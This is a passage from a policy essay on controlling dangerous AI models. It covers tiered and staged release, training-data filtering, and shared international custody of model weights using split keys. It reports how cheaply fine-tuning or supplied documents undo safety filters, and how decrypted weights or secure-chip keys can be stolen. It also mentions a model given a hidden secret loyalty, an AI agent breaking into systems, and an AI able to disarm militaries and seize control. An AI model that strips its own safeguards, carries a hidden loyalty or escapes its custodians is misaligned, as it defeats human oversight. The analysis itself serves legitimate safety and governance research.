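A test can also lead to partial release. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model was above the safety threshold but valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as approved scientists can use the medical data in UK Biobank. Other people could run it in a sandbox without getting its weights.

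The restricted downloads are the weak point, because one leak is enough to make the model public. If 500 laboratories hold copies and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39 per cent. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, when somebody posted its weights online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but whoever runs the sandbox can watch its users and cut them off, as with any closed model.

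The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting American AI companies from antitrust claims if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies want to cooperate against security threats, but antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers can't authorise researchers to contact their counterparts at other companies about security. American companies currently decide on each open release separately, so nobody can plan around the next one.

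These models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without threatening the companies' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute thinks this is possible but admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow. That range could disappear if Chinese developers published models with dangerous abilities that customers wanted, such as finding flaws in software. A company could also refuse the trade. People who fear concentrated power may dislike a law that helps the largest AI companies work together, even if it covers only safety, theft and distillation.

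### Opening one model in stages

A developer can also widen access to a single model gradually. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a procedure in which trusted defenders first use the model through the company's own service to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's servers, and selected safety researchers could examine its inner workings. The public would get monitored access before the company decided whether to publish the weights. At each stage the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supported, which might mean never publishing the weights.

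Thinking Machines' founder, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) recalls. OpenAI published increasingly large versions over the next nine months and then the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release can therefore end in full release, but GPT-2 was too weak to seriously test whether releasing a model in stages would reveal a danger.

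Before publishing its model Inkling in 2026, Thinking Machines ran internal tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. These versions did about as well as existing open models on tasks related to hacking and weapons, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. That comparison suits a single release, but if it were a rule for every developer, they could use the first dangerous open model to justify releasing all the later ones. Thinking Machines made the decision itself, and says it has yet to work out what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it.

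Developers can also give vetted defenders access as a standalone arrangement. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also serves vetted defenders. This approach makes most sense for defending against hacking, because one large software company can fix a flaw for millions of users. But the developer chooses who gets access, and it may overlook a small hospital or a foreign power company. An opposition newspaper is even less likely to get access if its government can pressure the developer.

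Casper described another option, called split deployment. A language model does its calculations in a series of layers, and the developer would publish some layers but run the others on its own servers. Researchers still have to show that this can be secure and efficient. If it worked, the developer could deny access to someone planning a poisoning, but a government could also order it to block a newspaper.

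### Filtering the training data

All these arrangements would be easier if developers could publish a model that lacked the dangerous knowledge. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights. Filtering removes dangerous documents before training, so the model never learns what they contain.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a milder version, for the last part of training, a small language model read the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

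To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a version of the test that didn't show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

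The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing biology. They withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added to finished models for comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either. Training models on false biology added no convincing protection and often improved their scores.

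Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information, because a model can understand a document without already knowing what it contains. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, did stop models from using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

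O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the model may add little. This is true for an expert, but a novice who finds a paper may still need a model to explain it. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues concede that resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much in absolute terms. Those steps use 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text in the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter takes under $100 of computing if the attacker already has suitable text to train on.

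O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the bigger obstacle. Their fairly harmless dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. That might stop a lone novice, but only one person has to restore a model's knowledge, because they can then publish the restored weights for everyone else.

Sometimes the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and left out all proteins from viruses. The filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 at most. Public databases hold many such sequences, so such a filter offers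 little protection against someone who knows the field.

### Suppressing knowledge or making it removable

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering by using some of the deleted documents to make models worse at the unwanted subject. After every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step that adjusted the weights so that the model predicted these documents less accurately. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. At a little over a billion parameters, their model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered one to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a tenth of that size, it needed only three times as much.

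If the advantage keeps growing with size, the method could be valuable for large models. So far the protection is very weak. Undoing it in the largest model took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, which by the usual rule of thumb would take one AI chip about half a minute. Undoing filtering alone took only 0.1 million tokens, far fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different subjects and measures (predicting text is different from answering questions). But a developer should not quote either figure as the strength of filtering in general.

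In the research that Amodei mentioned, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small removable module to each layer of a model for every sensitive subject. Training on virology, for example, mostly changed the virology modules and often left the rest of the model unchanged. The developer could then delete those modules, leaving a model that knew little virology. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, whereas filtering would require 16 separate runs.

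They tested this on models of up to 5 billion parameters, including one with modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and the knowledge was similarly hard to restore by fine-tuning. When the researchers hid the subject labels on half the training data, as might happen with real data, their method removed knowledge better than filtering. But larger models still knew more about a removed subject than smaller models. Roland and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, call the work preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products.

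Removing a module doesn't stop a user from supplying the information again. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested an earlier version of the idea, expected it to share this weakness with filtering. Thinking Machines also warns that a capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning. Biology may be relatively well suited to removal because much of it consists of specific experimental findings, whereas hacking relies more on ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep.

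Safeguards for open-weight models have often turned out weaker than their inventors reported. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of attacks for testing such models, reports that researchers often claim a safeguard resists thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best results in other researchers' tests are several hundred. It covers safeguards that developers add after the main training, and most of them failed. Filtering and removable modules work earlier in training and may do better, but Roland and colleagues, like Glarou and Jaggi, tested their own methods, so outsiders should try to break these safeguards before anyone relies on them.

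### If one developer publishes anyway

Tests and filters don't protect anyone from a developer that doesn't use them. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic took extra precautions with its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 that did better on some general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so R1 was not necessarily as risky. But the case shows how easily one company can release a model similar to one that another company is guarding. As with the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious developer decides for everyone whether such a model is released.

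A purely American rule would miss many of the models people use. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 per cent. The institute hopes that regular American releases would win some of those users back, but a poisoner will look for the model that helps him most, even if few other people use it.

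Amodei thinks China might agree to the global testing his rule requires, because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. China's draft export rules suggest that the government is willing to restrict Chinese companies' models, at least for its own reasons. But an agreement would also have to cover any other country where a developer could train a dangerous model, and the number of such countries will grow as training gets cheaper.

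A rule that somebody eventually breaks can still lengthen the adaptation buffer. If careful developers withhold a model and another developer publishes a similar one six months later, defenders gain six months to prepare.

### Who keeps what the public doesn't get

Selective release concentrates power least when the withheld ability is useful for mass killing and little else. Neither a president reading his opponents' messages nor a newspaper exposing him needs virology. If developers removed only this kind of knowledge, the public would still have nearly everything in an open model that could help it resist tyranny. This is the best argument for selective release, and filtering also seems to work best on specialised scientific knowledge.

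This is a poor argument for withholding abilities such as hacking, persuasion, military planning and AI research. These can help an attacker, but Davidson and his co-authors also think a small group could use exclusive access to several of them to seize power. If a company withholds them, a lone attacker can't download them, but the company and any government that can command it still have them. Removable modules would make this arrangement easy, since the developer could delete a module from the public version and keep it in its own. For closed models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the general public a filtered version and trusted users the full one, which would require someone to decide whom to trust.

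The same methods could also serve a censor. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering can remove historical events from a model as well as dangerous science, although this requires retraining the model from scratch, which only well-resourced organisations can do. According to the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when users ran the downloaded weights themselves. Dissidents with the right documents can retrain an open model to correct some of this. If researchers find a way to make removed knowledge very hard to restore, it will hinder those dissidents as much as would-be poisoners.

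Supporters of selective release reply that withholding a model doesn't have to be permanent. Thinking Machines says a model that is too risky today may become safe to publish as defences improve. A schedule like the Manhattan Institute's would also give the public a rough idea of when to expect the next model. Both replies work for models that can eventually pass the tests. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough for any open tier. They think keeping those models from most of the world may be the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree to it. The companies that trained the withheld models will keep them unless those governments also agree on who should control them.

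## Shared international custody of the most capable models

Shared custody is an arrangement in which several states or bodies must agree before anyone can use, copy or change a model. Its supporters want to keep the most dangerous models out of general circulation without leaving them to one company or government. Someone planning a poisoning couldn't download such a model, and a president couldn't use it against his opponents unless enough of the other custodians agreed. The idea is older than AI; in 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should own the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry.

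### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, inspect and license the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch thought this would make inspection easier, because inspectors who found anyone but the Authority running a dangerous plant would know it was illegal without having to work out what it was for.

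In return, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority its know-how, but only once the system of control was working. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no great power could veto in the Security Council.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to give something up first. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would hand over their bombs last. The United States could therefore have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium and thorium, and that the plan required it to give up both immediately.

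The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have given up its bombs before it could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building any.

Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think that abolishing it probably had no strategic value. The only real punishment for a great power would have been the threat of war, whatever the Security Council decided. Inspection was a more serious obstacle. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb could also have found targets for an American attack, so it is hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied the United States without alarming the Soviet Union.

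Neither government was keen on the deal. Many American officials saw the bomb as a useful threat and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says Stalin had launched a crash programme to build his own in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. On December 30, 1946, the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

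A less ambitious approach did better. A former adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) a 1947 Soviet proposal that closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons keep their own reactors, and international inspectors check that they don't divert material to make bombs.

AI would be harder to control than uranium. An inspector can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies develop most AI, that knowledge of how to build it is widespread, and that it costs less to get started. They also note that the world had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before negotiations over nuclear control began, and there may be no comparable warning for AI.

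### Designs for a joint AI project

The design closest to Baruch's is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one laboratory in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set size (the paper suggests 10^24 operations). The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and have no internet connection. It would begin with AI for specific scientific problems and share the results with all members after checking that they were safe.

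A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), says MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how the members would vote, which is a serious omission because MAGIC would own the world's only advanced AI.

Other people take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Its member states pay roughly according to their national income, but each has one vote on its council. The same voting rule would stop the richest country from dominating a joint AI laboratory, but it might also discourage that country from joining. Under its convention, CERN must publish its results, and the convention does not stop others from building particle accelerators. A joint AI laboratory that copied CERN would publish its weights instead of guarding them.

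Forethought, a research organisation, prefers the example of Intelsat, an international body founded in 1964 to build and own a network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a commercial body is a better guide than a physics laboratory or the wartime Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the idea into a draft treaty. It warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong, but includes them to give people something definite to criticise.

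The treaty's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

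The founders' agreement is the more reliable check on the United States. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares, but only countries could vote. If companies bought the full 23 per cent and the remaining 77 per cent counted as the whole vote, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 out of 77, just over two thirds.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes something much closer to the present system. One or more companies would develop AGI under a government's rules, and investors worldwide could own part of them. Bostrom also wants stronger corporate governance, protection against governments that might seize the companies, and whatever international agreements prove desirable and feasible. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, he considers the model robust because it relies on well-tested property rights.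 He doesn't have great confidence in it, but thinks somebody should work it out so that people can compare it with the alternatives.

| Design | Members | Votes | Who holds the weights | Permitted uses | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Not specified | One secure laboratory, or a few | Safety research and science, later general work | No AI chips or equipment to make them |
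| CERN model | Member states | One per state | A joint laboratory | Civilian research, with published results | No penalty |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, and others who buy shares | By investment, with 52% for the US | The founders, in encrypted parts | Commercial and public uses that members approve | No AI-related trade unless they stop training frontier models |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders anywhere | By shareholding, within government rules | The company | Whatever the government's rules allow | Left to further agreements |

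Bostrom's model spreads the profits from AI but not custody of it. Foreign shareholders would own part of the company, but the company would hold the weights and have to obey its own government. A foreigner who owned shares in Anthropic would still have lost access to its strongest models under the June 2026 order.

### Splitting the key

Under the Intelsat design, two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible". The cryptography for this has existed since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among many holders so that any group of a chosen size can recover it.

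Encryption makes the weights unreadable to anyone without the key. The key is a long number, so the custodians can split it among themselves and leave the encrypted files, which may exceed a terabyte, in ordinary storage. Suppose the key is 7 and any two custodians should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the system chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each custodian one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone is useless because lines through it can cross the axis at any height.

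If three custodians must agree, a parabola replaces the line, since it takes three points to determine one. A threshold of k custodians requires an equation with powers of x up to k − 1. Shamir's method uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock, so that a group smaller than k learns nothing about the key. Whoever chose the line or curve also knows the key, so the custodians would need to generate the key jointly or use a machine that erases it afterwards.

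Suppose there are five custodians, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning that it would help someone misuse the model. If any three can unlock the weights, the chance of capture is the chance that at least three are corrupt:

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086

Suppose each of five custodians has an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured. If any three can authorise use of the model, the chance that enough of them are captured to do so is about 0.9 per cent. If all five must agree, the chance falls to 0.1^5, or 0.001 per cent. But legitimate uses also need the custodians' consent. If each one has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing a legitimate request, the chance that at least one of the five refuses is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

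| Custodians who must agree, out of five | Chance of capture | Chance that refusals block a legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

How many custodians should have to agree depends on what the model can do. A deadlock could lead to many deaths if doctors needed the model to design a vaccine during an epidemic. But the custodians could reasonably require unanimity for a model useful mainly for making weapons, because a deadlock would do little harm.

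### When custodians fail together

These figures depend on the custodians being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance of an event that corrupts all five at once, and that otherwise each has a separate chance of about 5.3 per cent of being corrupt. Each custodian is still corrupt 10 per cent of the time, but the chance of capture is now about 5.1 per cent if three must agree and 5.0 per cent if all five must. Requiring unanimity therefore barely reduces the risk, which is 5,000 times what the simple calculation gave for unanimity.

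Such an event could be a war or a terrorist attack that leads every custodian to allow something it would normally refuse. They might also all believe the same lie, for instance that the person asking for the model wants to study vaccines. If they bought their security equipment from the same supplier, a single hidden flaw could expose all their shares of the key.

The safety of the Intelsat design depends heavily on whether its founders act independently. Capture would require six of the nine to agree, so if each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance of capture would be about 0.006 per cent. But five of the nine are the Five Eyes countries, whose intelligence services have worked together for decades. If those five always acted as one, with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, they would need only one of the other four to join them. The chance of capture would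 then be about 3.4 per cent, more than 500 times higher.

Custodians who distrust one another are less likely to fail together, which is a reason to include China. But they are also more likely to refuse one another's legitimate requests. An American biologist might wait a long time for Chinese consent, especially during a trade dispute.

### After the weights are unlocked

A split key protects a model only while the weights are encrypted. To run the model, somebody has to combine enough shares of the key to decrypt the weights for the chips. An engineer who copies the weights at that point can run them anywhere without the custodians' permission. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, because the copy is already decrypted. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays split among several parties, but their methods are far too slow for running large models.

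Secure hardware could reduce this risk. Some processors decrypt data inside a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Such a chip can prove to the custodians which software it is running, and they could release their shares only to software that blocks export of the weights. But in 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected areas in Intel and AMD server chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. They needed physical access to the machines, which a government could get by seizing a data centre on its own territory.

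Half of the data centres in the Intelsat design would be in the United States. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country kill switches in case the American government took control of the machines. The switches would have to work before American soldiers disconnected them, and they wouldn't affect a copy of a model already taken elsewhere. If any founder could use them alone, and each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so without good reason, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one did. Requiring several founders to agree would make a needless shutdown less likely but would slow down a necessary one.

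Inspectors would have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips or added a hidden network connection. A joint project with a monopoly would also need inspectors at other data centres, to check that nobody was training a rival model. These inspections would raise the same problem as in 1946, because access thorough enough to rule out secret training might also reveal military or commercial secrets.

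### Theft and rival projects

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and the American public didn't know its purpose until 1945. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed information to the Soviet Union, the country the Americans most wanted to keep the secret from. Soviet engineers still needed years to turn stolen designs into a bomb, whereas stolen model weights would be ready to use.

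Each additional member gives spies another target. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join but give few people access to the most sensitive research. That would help against spies, but most members would have to trust the few people with access.

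A country could also join and secretly train its own model. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept developing bombs throughout the 1946 negotiations, and the Soviet test in 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers. Large training runs are hard to hide, but MAGIC's limit of 10^24 operations is much lower than the thresholds in current laws. About 290 chips could reach it in 100 days at the speed assumed earlier for larger runs.

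Better training methods would make a rival project even easier to hide. If the computing needed to train an equally good model fell by two-thirds each year, about 11 chips would be enough after three years. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as methods improved, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips. The joint laboratory might speed this up, because its techniques for building safer models could make outside models more powerful if they became public. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the laboratory to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

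Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so locking up today's strongest model would soon achieve little unless members also stopped anyone else from training its equal. Forethought would have members ban frontier training outside the project and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A bigger lead would let the project slow down when it reached a dangerous stage, though Forethought accepts that building this lead would also bring that stage closer.

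### Who is left out, and who might take control

Under the Intelsat design, the nine founders, which have about 9 per cent of the world's population, would own 67 per cent of the shares. All countries that agreed not to train frontier models would divide another 10 per cent and get cheap, restricted access to the project's models. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions.

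Cutting off AI-related trade might persuade a small country to cooperate, but it would work much less well against China, which develops its own models, is trying to replace American chips and already has its own international AI organisation. If China saw a joint project as an American alliance, it might race harder.

The joint body could itself become the danger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build an AI far more capable than people might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other military power, though it calls this speculative. If this is right, whoever controlled the project could rule the world, and leaving would no longer protect the members who had counted on that option.

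Dividing control among governments makes it less likely that one of them will seize the project, because each has a reason to stop the others. It also protects against a coup in one country, since a president would need foreign accomplices to use the shared model. But governments can agree to act against their citizens' interests. They might all be willing to use the model for surveillance, or to deny it to a newspaper that had embarrassed several of them. An opposition group would have no share of the key to the model and no copy of its own.

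Custody also doesn't reveal what the developers have trained a model to do. The custodians could encrypt and guard a model without knowing that an engineer had given it a secret loyalty to somebody else. They would need to supervise the training and test the finished model, which requires experts that some member countries don't have.

### Talks between the United States and China

No government has come close to shared custody of advanced AI, but the United States and China are talking. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This concern is close to the worry about poisoners, and both governments can share it without trusting each other much.

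In September the leaders of the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share. Amodei called for global cooperation on AI the same month, but as the head of a company he can't commit a government to it.

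In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo said one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

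The November meetings added a little. On November 10, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

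BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and the United States had tightened its chip restrictions days earlier. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

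Shared custody would let each government refuse permission before a model was used, while an incident channel lets one warn the other after something has gone wrong. The two countries have announced nothing that gives either a share of a key, a vote on the other's models or inspectors in the other's data centres. Exchanging test methods might eventually help them agree on which models are dangerous enough to restrict, but they would still have to decide who would hold the keys.

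But politics can change quickly after a shock. Seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, a State Department committee had a detailed plan to hand America's atomic plants to an international body. Forethought wants a design for a joint AI project to be ready for a similar moment, when governments might have very little time to negotiate over votes and keys.
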